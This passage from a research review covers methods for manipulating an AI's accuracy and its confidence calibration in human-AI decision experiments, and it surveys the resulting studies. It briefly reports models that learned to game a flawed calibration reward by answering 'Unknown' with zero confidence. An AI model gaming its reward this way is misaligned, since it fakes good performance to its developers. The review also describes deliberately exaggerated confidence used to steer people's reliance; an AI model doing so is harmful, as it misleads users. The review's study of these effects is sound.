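| 50% and 90% (too extreme) | 70% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 65% and 75% (too moderate) | 70% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Scores that are too high mainly exaggerate the AI's accuracy, while scores that are too extreme exaggerate its discrimination by making the two halves look more different than they are. Both cases have an ECE of 0.10, so ECE cannot distinguish them.

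Medical statisticians report the two kinds of error separately. *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* explains that the calibration intercept shows whether predictions are systematically too high or too low, while the calibration slope shows whether they are too extreme or too moderate. On a plain percentage scale, the stretched scores have a slope of 0.5, because accuracy rises by only 20 points between the two halves while the score rises by 40. The overconfident scores have the ideal slope of 1, but every score is 10 points too high.

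Stretching the scores and raising them all would also affect people differently. Some people might follow the AI whenever its score is higher than their own confidence. Among them, someone who is 55% sure would follow all of the calibrated AI's recommendations, but with the stretched scores would reject the weaker half, which is right 60% of the time. Someone who is 85% sure would follow none of the calibrated AI's recommendations, but with the stretched scores would accept the stronger half, which is right only 80% of the time. Stretching therefore makes some of these people rely too little and others too much, and their average reliance may not change. Raising every score can only increase their reliance. An experiment with stretched scores could show that calibration error harms joint accuracy at a constant mean confidence, but it would not measure the effect of general overconfidence.

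A wider spread of scores is useful when it reflects extra information. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* applies a result by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that if one set of calibrated judgments is more spread out than another around the same mean (a mean-preserving spread), it is at least as useful to any decision-maker. The stretched scores are more spread out than the originals, but they are no longer calibrated and contain no extra information.

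The experimenter must also stretch the classifier's confidence in its chosen answer, rather than the probability it gives to one particular class. The image classifier in that study gave the probability that a cell was cancerous, from 0% to 100%. If its probabilities for two cells move from 20% and 80% to 10% and 90%, their average stays at 50%, but its confidence in its chosen answer rises from 80% to 90% for both cells. Recalibration made the study's underconfident classifier give more extreme probabilities in this way, which raised its mean confidence.

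### Ceilings and floors

Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence cannot exceed 100% minus accuracy. A classifier that is 94% accurate can be overconfident by at most 6 percentage points. If researchers want a 60% accurate AI and a 90% accurate AI to be equally overconfident, they can make each overconfident by at most 10 points.

In a task with two options, confidence also has a floor. Merkle explains that confidence in a chosen answer should not be below 50%, because the other answer would then be the better choice. Underconfidence therefore cannot exceed accuracy minus 50%. Juslin and colleagues describe these "definite mathematical constraints" for human judges. A judge who is 50% accurate cannot be underconfident, and one who is 100% accurate cannot be overconfident. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for these limits and for the built-in link between accuracy and overconfidence,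 the hard-easy effect almost disappeared from the studies they reviewed.

These limits restrict which accuracy levels an experimenter can use when comparing an overconfident and an underconfident version of an AI. If one version is overconfident by 10 percentage points and the other underconfident by 10, their shared accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. For 20 points the range is 70% to 80%, and for 25 points the accuracy must be 75%.

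Calibrated AIs have even less freedom in the scores they can give. In a two-option task, a calibrated AI with 50% accuracy must always give a score of 50%, because its scores average 50% and none can be lower. A calibrated AI that is always right must always give 100%. When accuracy is close to 100%, most scores must be high. If accuracy is 94%, the scores average 6 points below 100%, so at most 60% of them can be 10 or more points below it. In the cell experiment, the recalibrated classifier gave over 80% of the images a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%.

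Since the scores of a calibrated AI can vary only within these limits, its discrimination has a ceiling too. Consider two recommendations with calibrated scores *p* and *p′*, where *p* is higher. The chance that the higher-scored one is right and the other wrong is *p*(1 − *p′*), and the chance of the reverse is *p′*(1 − *p*). The difference between these is simply *p* − *p′*. Let *D* be the average difference in score between two randomly chosen recommendations. The chance that such a pair contains one right and one wrong recommendation is 2*a*(1 − *a*), which gives

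$$2 \times \text{AUC} - 1 = \frac{D}{2a(1-a)}$$

For the example AI, half of all pairs differ by 0.2, so *D* is 0.1 and the AUC is 0.62, as before. The left-hand side is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models* (Wu and Lee, 2014) uses it to measure how far a model separates patients' predicted risks.

The AUC is therefore highest when the scores are as far apart as possible. With a floor of 50%, this means that every score is either 50% or 100%. To have a mean of 70%, the AI must give 100% to 40 of its 100 recommendations and 50% to the other 60. The 40 are all correct, and the 60 divide into 30 correct and 30 wrong. A randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a wrong one with probability 40/70 and ties with it with probability 30/70. The AUC is 40/70 + 15/70, or about 0.79. For any accuracy from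 50% to 100%, the same steps give

$$\text{maximum AUC} = \frac{2a-1}{a} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1-a}{a} = 1.5 - \frac{0.5}{a}$$

More answer options loosen the limit because they lower the floor. With *K* options, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/*K*, and the maximum becomes

$$\text{maximum AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - 1/K}{2a\,(1 - 1/K)}$$

| Accuracy | 2 options | 4 options | 16 options |
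|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Simulations by van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, agree with these calculations. Van Dalen generated perfectly calibrated risk scores for 100,000 imaginary patients and calculated the AUC for several distributions of scores. When the scores lay between 50% and 100% with a mean of 75%, the AUC was 0.61 if they clustered around the middle, 0.72 if they were evenly spread and 0.79 if they clustered near the two ends. The maximum possible AUC for calibrated scores at 75% accuracy is 0.83.

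This ceiling comes from the floor on confidence, not from a general conflict between calibration and discrimination. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016) shows that a calibrated model of disease risk can have any AUC from 0.5 to 1. The paper rejects an earlier argument that a perfectly calibrated model cannot have an AUC above 0.83, because that argument assumed that scores are evenly spread from 0% to 100%.

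An experimenter can exceed the ceiling by inventing the AI's confidence scores, but the resulting AI will behave oddly. In a task with four colours, Li and Steyvers included an AI with 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99, above the ceiling of 0.91. Their confidence scale, which ran from 0 for a pure guess to 100 for certainty, does not explain the excess, because relabelling scores without changing their order leaves the AUC unchanged. Such an AI must sometimes recommend a colour that, given the AI's confidence score, has less than a 25% chance of being right, when another colour would be a better choice.

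### Which properties can be manipulated independently?

Whether a study has manipulated accuracy and calibration independently can depend on how calibration is measured and on what else is supposed to stay constant.

| What changes | What stays the same | Is it possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | Accuracy and mean confidence | No |
| Accuracy | Mean confidence and perfect calibration | No |
| Accuracy | Perfect calibration and AUC | Yes, up to the lower AUC ceiling |
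| Accuracy | Mean confidence and ECE | Yes, if both AIs are miscalibrated |
| ECE | Accuracy, mean confidence and AUC | Yes, if the scores have room to stretch |
| AUC | Accuracy, mean confidence and perfect calibration | Yes, up to the AUC ceiling |

To test the effect of higher accuracy with the same calibration and AUC, an experimenter could compare the example AI with one that is 80% accurate and gives calibrated scores of about 72% to half of its recommendations and 88% to the other half. Both AIs have an AUC of 0.62, but their mean confidence differs by 10 points.

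Two AIs with different accuracy can have the same mean confidence and ECE, but their confidence scores may then be wrong in opposite directions. For example, one AI could be 60% accurate and another 80%, both with a mean confidence of 70% and an ECE of 0.10. The less accurate AI would be overconfident and the more accurate one underconfident.

How far the scores can be stretched also depends on how many options the task has. With two options, the example AI's scores can go no further than 50% and 90%, because the lower score can't fall below 50%. With four options, the experimenter could stretch them to 40% and 100%, which would double the calibration error to 0.20.

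## How can an experimenter change one property and leave the other alone?

An experimenter can worsen an AI's calibration by altering its confidence scores, using the same methods engineers use to correct it. Changing accuracy is harder because new recommendations or new cases usually introduce other differences.

### Temperature scaling

A neural network that classifies images computes a number, called a logit, for each option and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature *T*, before that conversion. An experimenter who has only the probabilities can get the same result from them, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show:

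$$\text{new } p_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of option *k*. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more moderate, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With two options, the formula raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. A score of 88% means odds of 7.33 to 1. At *T* = 2 the odds fall to their square root, 2.71 to 1, and the score becomes 73%. At *T* = 0.5 the odds are squared, and the score becomes 98%.

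Temperature scaling does not change which option is most probable, so no recommendation changes. Guo and colleagues introduced the method for calibrating neural networks in 2017. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the correct answers the highest likelihood on a set of labelled cases held out of training. For one of Guo and colleagues' networks, which sorted images into 100 categories, this cut the calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013. The labelled set must be large enough to include some of the model's mistakes. If the model gets every case right, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every score becomes 100%.

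An experimenter can also pick a temperature that makes a calibrated AI overconfident or underconfident. The table shows this for the example AI, which gives half of its recommendations 60% confidence and the other half 80%.

| Temperature | Scores on the weaker and stronger half | Mean confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 68% and 93% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 60% and 80% | 70% | 0 | 0.62 |
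| 2.2 | 55% and 65% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.62 |

Accuracy and AUC stay the same, but the temperature changes the spread of the scores as well as their level. The two scores are 25 points apart in the overconfident version and only about 11 apart in the underconfident version, so the first exaggerates the AI's discrimination and the second understates it. The experimenter can change the level alone by adding the same number of points to every score.

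With more than two options, temperature scaling can also change how recommendations rank by confidence. Suppose the AI gives three options probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% on one case, and 58%, 41% and 1% on another. At *T* = 2 the top scores become 46% and 51%, so the second case overtakes the first. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains why this happens and finds that the effect on ranking is usually small. An experimenter can check for the problem by measuring AUC before and after scaling, or avoid it by treating the top score as a two-way probability (right or wrong) and rescaling only that.

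### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which is for tasks with two options, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, called the offset. Temperature scaling is the special case with an offset of zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The offset is useful if a model predicts one answer too often, such as rain, but it can change recommendations. For example, an offset of −0.3 with no other change lowers a 55% chance of rain to 48%, which switches the forecast from rain to no rain.

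The offset can also reorder the confidence scores. For example, it lowers a 70% chance of rain to 63% and a 32% chance to 26%. The AI was slightly more confident in its forecast of rain (70%) than in its forecast of dry weather (68%), but after the offset it is more confident in the dry forecast (74% against 63%).

Isotonic regression sorts the labelled cases by score and, without assuming a formula, fits the staircase that comes closest to the actual results without stepping down. Every score on the same step gets the same new value, which creates ties. A recommendation near 50% can flip here too. If the forecasts between 50% and 55% share a step and it rained on 46% of those days, they all become 46%.

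None of the methods that Nizri and colleagues compared changed the accuracy of their rain forecaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. An experimenter can prevent even these changes by recalibrating the AI's confidence in its chosen answer and leaving the answer alone. In a two-option task, a recalibrated score below 50% would look odd because it implies that the other option is more likely, so the scores might need a floor of 50%.

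Tied scores can reduce discrimination. Histogram binning replaces all the scores within a range with a single value, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that this lowered AUC because it left only about ten different scores. Isotonic regression also merges scores but had the best AUC in the same comparison, so the loss in AUC depends on which scores the method merges.

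Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method applying a linear formula to the logits that never changes a recommendation. That makes it a sensible default for an experimenter working with a real classifier.

### Methods for current language models

Researchers still use temperature scaling on recent models. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) applied it to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering, and fitted each temperature on 300 questions or fewer. Temperature scaling is different from the temperature setting that many language models offer users. That setting affects the choice of each word as the model writes, so it can change the answer as well as the confidence.

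Other methods train a model to state better confidence scores. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this training raised the average confidence of one model, Qwen3-8B, from about 88% to more than 98% and made the model more overconfident.

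*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward, so that the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's stated confidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts, the resulting model had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). But its AUC was also higher (0.69 against 0.50), so an experiment that compared people's use of the two models would confound calibration with discrimination.

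Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Their version of Qwen3-8B matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on five sets of mathematics problems, and its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after. Part of that drop came with the model's higher accuracy after training. *RL-ARC* (2026) also aims to improve calibration without a substantial loss of accuracy.

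Rewarding a model for calibration can reduce its accuracy. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for its Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A model that always answers wrongly with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score, and some models they trained on flawed rewards learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With better rewards, they could push models towards overconfidence or underconfidence, mostly at similar accuracy.

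Two separately trained models give different answers to many individual questions even if their overall accuracy is equal, so an experimenter is safer taking one model's answers and changing only the confidence scores beside them. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this as a comparison, using a second model to score the first model's finished answers. The calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.07 without changing any answers, although AUC rose here too, from 0.50 to 0.66.

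### Changing accuracy

An experimenter can get two levels of accuracy by training two models, or by saving one model early and late in its training, and then recalibrating each on held-out cases. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) recalibrated this way, fitting a separate temperature to each trained model on 5% of the data. The held-out cases must resemble those in the experiment. If Tejeda Lemus and colleagues had fitted one temperature to each classifier across all eight noise levels, a classifier could still have been underconfident on clear photographs and overconfident on noisy ones. Recalibration also does not remove differences in discrimination or in the kinds of mistakes the models make.

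The experimenter could instead use one model and vary its accuracy by choosing different cases. But cases that are easy for an AI are often easy for people, so the participants' own accuracy would change too. A pilot study can measure how often people get each case right without advice. The experimenter can then pick two sets of cases that are equally hard for people but differ in how often the AI gets them right.

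Choosing cases by whether the AI got them right also makes the AI less calibrated. Suppose an experimenter lowers the example AI's accuracy from 70% to 60% by dropping 25 of its 70 correct recommendations at random. On average, recommendations with a score of 60% are then right only 49% of the time, and those with a score of 80% only 72% of the time. Choosing cases by their score, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids this problem. If an AI is calibrated, 80% of its recommendations with a score of 80% should be right, however many of them the experimenter includes.

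With scripted advice, the experimenter decides which recommendations will be correct and writes wrong answers for the rest, so two groups can see the same photographs and the same confidence scores but receive advice of different accuracy. However, scripted mistakes may not look like real ones. A real classifier might mistake a blurred dog for a bear, but a script that places errors at random might label a sharp photograph of a truck as a bear. Participants can reject that error whatever its score, and may trust the AI less afterwards. Using a real model's second-ranked label as the wrong answer makes the errors more plausible. Placing errors on cases that people also get wrong does too, but it makes participants less able to catch them.

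Simple artificial tasks reduce this problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers showed participants three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. One colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each, so no wrong answer was more plausible than another.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, went further and gave the colours equal numbers of dots. No colour was the most common, so the program could count the AI's answer as right or wrong as the design required. Participants judged only whether the AI was correct, guided only by its score. None of the AI's errors could look implausible, but participants also had no useful knowledge of their own to weigh against its advice.

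### Simulating an AI with chosen properties

Both dot experiments used a simulated AI based on signal detection theory, which models how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. The program makes each recommendation correct with probability *θ*. It then draws a confidence score *c* from one of two distributions, depending on whether the recommendation is correct. Both distributions are logit-normal, meaning that the log-odds of the score, $L(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, follow a normal distribution. This normal distribution has mean $\mu_1$ for correct recommendations and $\mu_0$ for wrong ones, with standard deviation *σ* for both.

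| Property | What sets it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | *θ* |
| Discrimination | The distance between the means in standard deviations, $d = (\mu_1-\mu_0)/\sigma$ |
| General level of confidence | The midpoint of the means, $(\mu_1+\mu_0)/2$ |

The AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If *d* is 1, the AUC is 0.76. Raising both means by the same amount increases the AI's confidence without changing its accuracy or AUC.

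Calibration depends on all the parameters together. Bayes' rule gives the actual chance that a recommendation with score *c* is correct:

$$L(\text{chance correct}) = L(\theta) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(L(c) - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right)$$

The AI is calibrated if the right-hand side reduces to *L*(*c*). That requires the fraction to equal 1 and the midpoint of the means to equal *L*(*θ*). For any chosen accuracy and value of *d*, the experimenter can therefore get a calibrated AI by setting

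$$\sigma = d, \qquad \mu_1 = L(\theta) + \frac{d^2}{2}, \qquad \mu_0 = L(\theta) - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

The table applies this with *d* = 1, so all four simulated AIs have an AUC of 0.76.

| Simulated AI | *θ* | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_0$ | Share correct at a score of 60% | Share correct at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 60% | 80% |
| Calibrated, 80% accurate | 0.80 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 60% | 80% |
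| Both means raised by 0.69 | 0.70 | 2.04 | 1.04 | 43% | 67% |
| Only *θ* raised | 0.80 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 72% | 87% |

The last row shows that raising only the accuracy setting makes the AI underconfident, so the experimenter must also change both means.

Matching the AI's mean confidence to its accuracy is not enough to calibrate it either. In *Learning to Trust*, the AI's accuracy and mean confidence were both 50% in the "standard" condition, where its scores had means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. But the fraction in the formula is 8 instead of 1, so a recommendation with a score of 70% was correct more than 99% of the time. By this formula, the calibration error was about 0.25 in the standard condition and about 0.29 in the overconfident one, which had means of 2 and 0. Li and Steyvers separated the distributions widely to make the AI's pattern easy to learn. Their experiment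 can show how people respond when confidence shifts, but it does not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one.

The generator also does not apply the 50% floor on confidence in two-option tasks, so about 17% of the scores from the first AI in the table would be below it. A simple alternative is to choose the scores first, all between 50% and 100%, and make each recommendation correct with a probability equal to its score. The resulting AI is calibrated for any choice of scores.

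### Checking what participants actually saw

A calibrated AI can look miscalibrated by chance in a short session, so an experiment needs a manipulation check, which tests whether participants received the intended difference. The check should start with the accuracy, mean confidence and AUC of the recommendations each participant saw.

If an AI has accuracy *a* and each participant sees *n* independent recommendations, the standard deviation of the accuracy they observe is

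$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

for 20 recommendations at 80% accuracy. About one participant in five would see 14 or fewer correct recommendations, and another one in five would see 18 or more.

Nizri and colleagues gave each participant 20 randomly drawn scenarios. Recalibration had reduced the rain forecaster's calibration error by about 8 points, which was no larger than the typical chance variation in accuracy between participants, 9 points. Because each participant had a separate draw, the chance error in average accuracy for a group of 30 was only about 1.6 points. If everyone had seen the same 20 scenarios, the group's chance error would have been 9 points, and recruiting more people would not have reduced it.

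Longer sessions reduce the random variation in the AI's observed accuracy, but only slowly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, participants saw 100 recommendations, and at 66% accuracy the standard deviation was still almost 5 percentage points. Halving it would have required 400 recommendations.

Calibration error is especially unreliable in small samples because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy increase it, whichever direction they go. If someone sees 10 recommendations from each half of the perfectly calibrated example AI, the calibration error in that sample will be about 0.11 on average, slightly more than the true error of 0.10 for the version whose scores are all 10 points too high.

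An experimenter can remove most of this noise by fixing in advance how many recommendations are correct at each confidence score. Exactly 6 of 10 recommendations with a score of 60% would be correct, and exactly 8 of 10 with a score of 80%. Each participant would see them in a different random order. Fixing the proportions works best with only a few different scores, since a single recommendation can't be right 60% of the time. The order still matters if participants learn the correct answers as they go, because several early errors could lower their trust before the proportions even out. The experimenter could limit such runs by balancing each block of 10 recommendations, with 3 of 5 correct at 60% and 4 of 5 at 80%.

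## What happens when accuracy is fixed and only the expressed confidence changes?

When an AI expresses more confidence in the same answers, people tend to follow it more often. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether this improves their decisions. In one, overconfidence and underconfidence both reduced the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. In another, exaggerated confidence increased it, and in a third, recalibrating a model hardly changed people's behaviour. The results probably differ partly because following an AI more often only helps people if it is better at the task than they are.

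### Shifting every score up or down

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, using three AIs that were all 70% accurate but had a mean confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. The 126 participants, 42 for each AI, decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photograph, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. They practised on 10 photographs, rated their trust in the AI and then judged 30 more. They never learned which answers were right.

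| | Underconfident (60%) | Matched (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Reported over-reliance | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Reported under-reliance | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Answers corrected, out of 30 (estimate) | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Answers spoiled, out of 30 (estimate) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

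People gained 4.7 points less from the overconfident AI than from the AI whose confidence matched its accuracy (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.9), and 5.4 points less from the underconfident one (2.1 to 8.7).

The estimates in the table are calculated from the published averages. With the matched AI, people switched to the correct answer in 27% of the 21 cases where the AI was right, which corrected 5.7 answers. Their accuracy rose by 11.9 points, or 3.6 answers out of 30, so they must have changed about 2.1 right answers to wrong ones. Underconfidence did harm mainly because people left more of their errors uncorrected. With overconfidence, the number of corrections stayed almost the same, but people changed more right answers to wrong ones.

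The under-reliance rates look very high because they include photographs that people had already got right, where they had no reason to switch answers. People working alone were 65% accurate in this task. If that also held for the 21 photographs that the AI got right, each person would have disagreed with about seven correct recommendations, and would have rejected roughly a quarter of those from the matched AI and half of those from the underconfident one. The definition of over-reliance is less clear, and could be a share of either the wrong recommendations or the recommendations that people adopted.

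Few participants noticed the miscalibration. After the practice photographs, 29% of those with the underconfident AI called it underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI called it overconfident. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have been right 33% of the time. Most people thought the confidence was appropriate, and trust in the AI's answers, scores and general ability did not differ significantly between groups.

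The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In this analysis, changes in reliance accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. This adds little, because the gain in accuracy is by definition the number of answers people switched from wrong to right minus the number they switched from right to wrong.

The experiment isolates the effect of displayed confidence, since the AIs were equally accurate. But overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so with only one level of accuracy, the results cannot show whether people responded to miscalibration or just to higher and lower numbers. Joint accuracy was highest when confidence matched accuracy, which suggests that calibration matters. This evidence would be stronger if the best level of confidence rose to 80% for an AI that was 80% accurate.

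Li and colleagues also matched only the averages. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the mean, and the researchers do not report whether correct answers had higher scores than wrong ones. If the scores were evenly spread and unrelated to correctness, the calibration error would be 7.5 points for the "well-calibrated" AI and 10.8 for the other two. The groups would then differ much more in the direction of the error than in its size.

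### Recalibrating or exaggerating a model's probabilities

Recalibrating a real model may have a much smaller effect. Nizri and colleagues showed some people a neural network's original probabilities and others the same network's probabilities recalibrated with isotonic regression. In the rain task, recalibration removed nearly all of the network's 9-point calibration error and hardly changed its accuracy. For a second network, which predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, calibration error fell from 0.064 to 0.006 and accuracy stayed at about 80%.

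Each participant saw 20 cases. In the rain task, 30 people per group saw only the chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 35 people per group read about the borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then revise their rating. After each case, participants learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

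Recalibration made no significant difference to trust in either task. The researchers measured behaviour as the correlation between the model's probabilities and each person's ratings. Recalibration increased the average correlation marginally in the rain task and reduced it slightly in the loan task.

However, a correlation can miss a general change in reliance. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain on three days at 60%, 70% and 80%, and someone rates their willingness to cancel as 2, 3 and 4. If the model gives 70%, 80% and 90% instead, the ratings might rise to 3, 4 and 5. The person is more willing to cancel every time, but the correlation is perfect in both cases. Nizri and colleagues do not report whether recalibration led to better decisions, such as cancelling more often on days when it rained.

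The groups were also small. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, overconfidence increased switching by about 0.6 standard deviations. A study with 30 people per group would miss an effect of that size about a third of the time. The measures could detect an extreme failure, though. Trust was significantly lower in another group, where the outcomes were random and unrelated to the predictions.

Nizri and colleagues showed two further groups probabilities that they had deliberately made more extreme. They did this to compensate for a bias described by Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The formula turns an 80% chance of rain into about 94% and a 20% chance into about 13%. When the researchers applied it to the recalibrated model, people's ratings followed the probabilities significantly more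 closely than with recalibration alone, in both tasks. Trust did not change significantly. The exaggerated probabilities are no longer calibrated, so in this study distorting the probabilities influenced behaviour more than calibrating them did. However, people who follow a model's probabilities more closely do not necessarily make better decisions.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, measured joint accuracy and found that exaggerating the AI's confidence could increase it. They learned a formula for the exaggeration from data instead of taking one from psychology. They first collected 7,871 responses from 246 people in four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, identifying the city in a photograph, detecting sarcasm in online comments and judging a person's income from census data. Each task had 32 two-option questions.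 People answered by moving a pointer along a scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale and could then move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants.

People changed their response about half of the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice, and another to predict how far the person would move the pointer. They then used this model of human behaviour to find the adjustment to the advice that would make people's final answers as good as possible. The adjustment had the form

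$$L(\text{new score}) = \alpha\,L(\text{old score}) + \beta$$

where *L* is the log-odds of the score for the recommended answer. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 changes nothing. If α stays at 1 and β rises to 1, a score of 60% becomes 80% and no score can be below 73%. The adjustment resembles Platt scaling, but it always pushes towards the answer already recommended, so it never changes a recommendation. The learned version had a large β, which removed weak advice altogether.

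To test this, the researchers recruited 50 new people per task in the United States and randomly gave them either the original or the adjusted scores. The adjusted scores improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a further UK test with 50 people per task, they improved accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across both countries, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009).

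A small follow-up experiment suggests why exaggeration helped. The researchers gave 100 people one of four forms of advice on the paintings, two of which expressed the same confidence in every answer. The table shows how much the advice improved accuracy, adjusted for differences in people's first answers.

| Confidence shown with the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original scores | 19.0 points |
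| Scores after the learned adjustment | 28.5 points |
| 75% for every answer | 26.5 points |
| 97.5% for every answer | 29.1 points |

Constant confidence scores can't distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, yet they helped people more than the original scores did. They seem to have helped by making people more willing to follow the advice, which was 90% accurate, while people working alone were only 64% accurate. With about 25 people in each group, the ranking of the three altered versions is uncertain.

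The original advice may also have been underconfident on the paintings. Its calibration error was 0.074, but the researchers calculated this across all four tasks, and its accuracy varied greatly between them. The instructions also described the advice as about 80% accurate, well below its true accuracy on the paintings. Raising the confidence scores may have partly corrected these understatements. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

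### Matching confidence to correctness, one answer at a time

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reported a much larger benefit from calibration but used the word differently. The researchers asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw an AI's suggestion with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people alone had solved about 26%.

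The researchers called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated suggestions, seven had miscalibrated ones and five had medium-confidence ones. The advice improved accuracy by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

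These labels apply to single answers, whereas calibration in the usual sense is a property of a set of answers. Suppose an AI gives ten answers with 80% confidence and gets eight right, then gives ten with 40% confidence and gets four right. It is perfectly calibrated, but Fregosi and colleagues would call six of its answers miscalibrated: the two wrong answers given with high confidence and the four right answers given with low confidence. To have no such answers, an AI would need high confidence whenever it was right and low confidence whenever it was wrong, which is perfect discrimination (an AUC of 1). The study therefore compares cases in which one AI's confidence matched its correctness with cases in which it didn't, rather than a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one.

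When the correctness of the advice is fixed, comparing calibrated with miscalibrated suggestions is the same as comparing low with high confidence. For example, all the miscalibrated wrong suggestions had high confidence, and all the calibrated wrong ones had low confidence. The study's index of automation bias, the tendency to give up a right answer for wrong advice, was therefore 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence suggestions, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence ones. The index of conservatism bias, the tendency to keep a wrong answer despite correct advice, was about 6 when confidence was low and 0.5 when it was high. Values above 1 mean that people kept the wrong answer more often than they corrected it. So people followed confident advice more readily whether it was right or wrong.

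The classes also contained different puzzles, and every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice. Some of the 18-point difference could therefore come from the puzzles. The mix of right and wrong advice matters too, because wrong advice can hardly improve anyone's accuracy. Suppose that correct advice raises accuracy by 40 points and wrong advice lowers it by 5, regardless of the confidence expressed. A class with six correct suggestions out of eight would show a gain of 29 points, and a class with two out of seven would show a gain of 8.

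The results for medium confidence may reflect such differences between puzzles. People were less likely to accept wrong advice given with medium confidence (an index of 0.07) than with low confidence (0.14). If confidence were the only influence, they should have been more likely to accept it. The large number of participants does not solve this problem, because the main comparison rests on 15 puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order and items may have affected their results. Showing each puzzle with high confidence to some people and low confidence to others would keep differences between puzzles from affecting the comparison.

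### Changing the wording of an answer

Language models often express confidence in words, and researchers can change those words without changing the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues did this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with eight yes-or-no medical questions. They took answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong, and presented them as coming from a fictional search engine. One group saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. All 404 participants could also search the internet.

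| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
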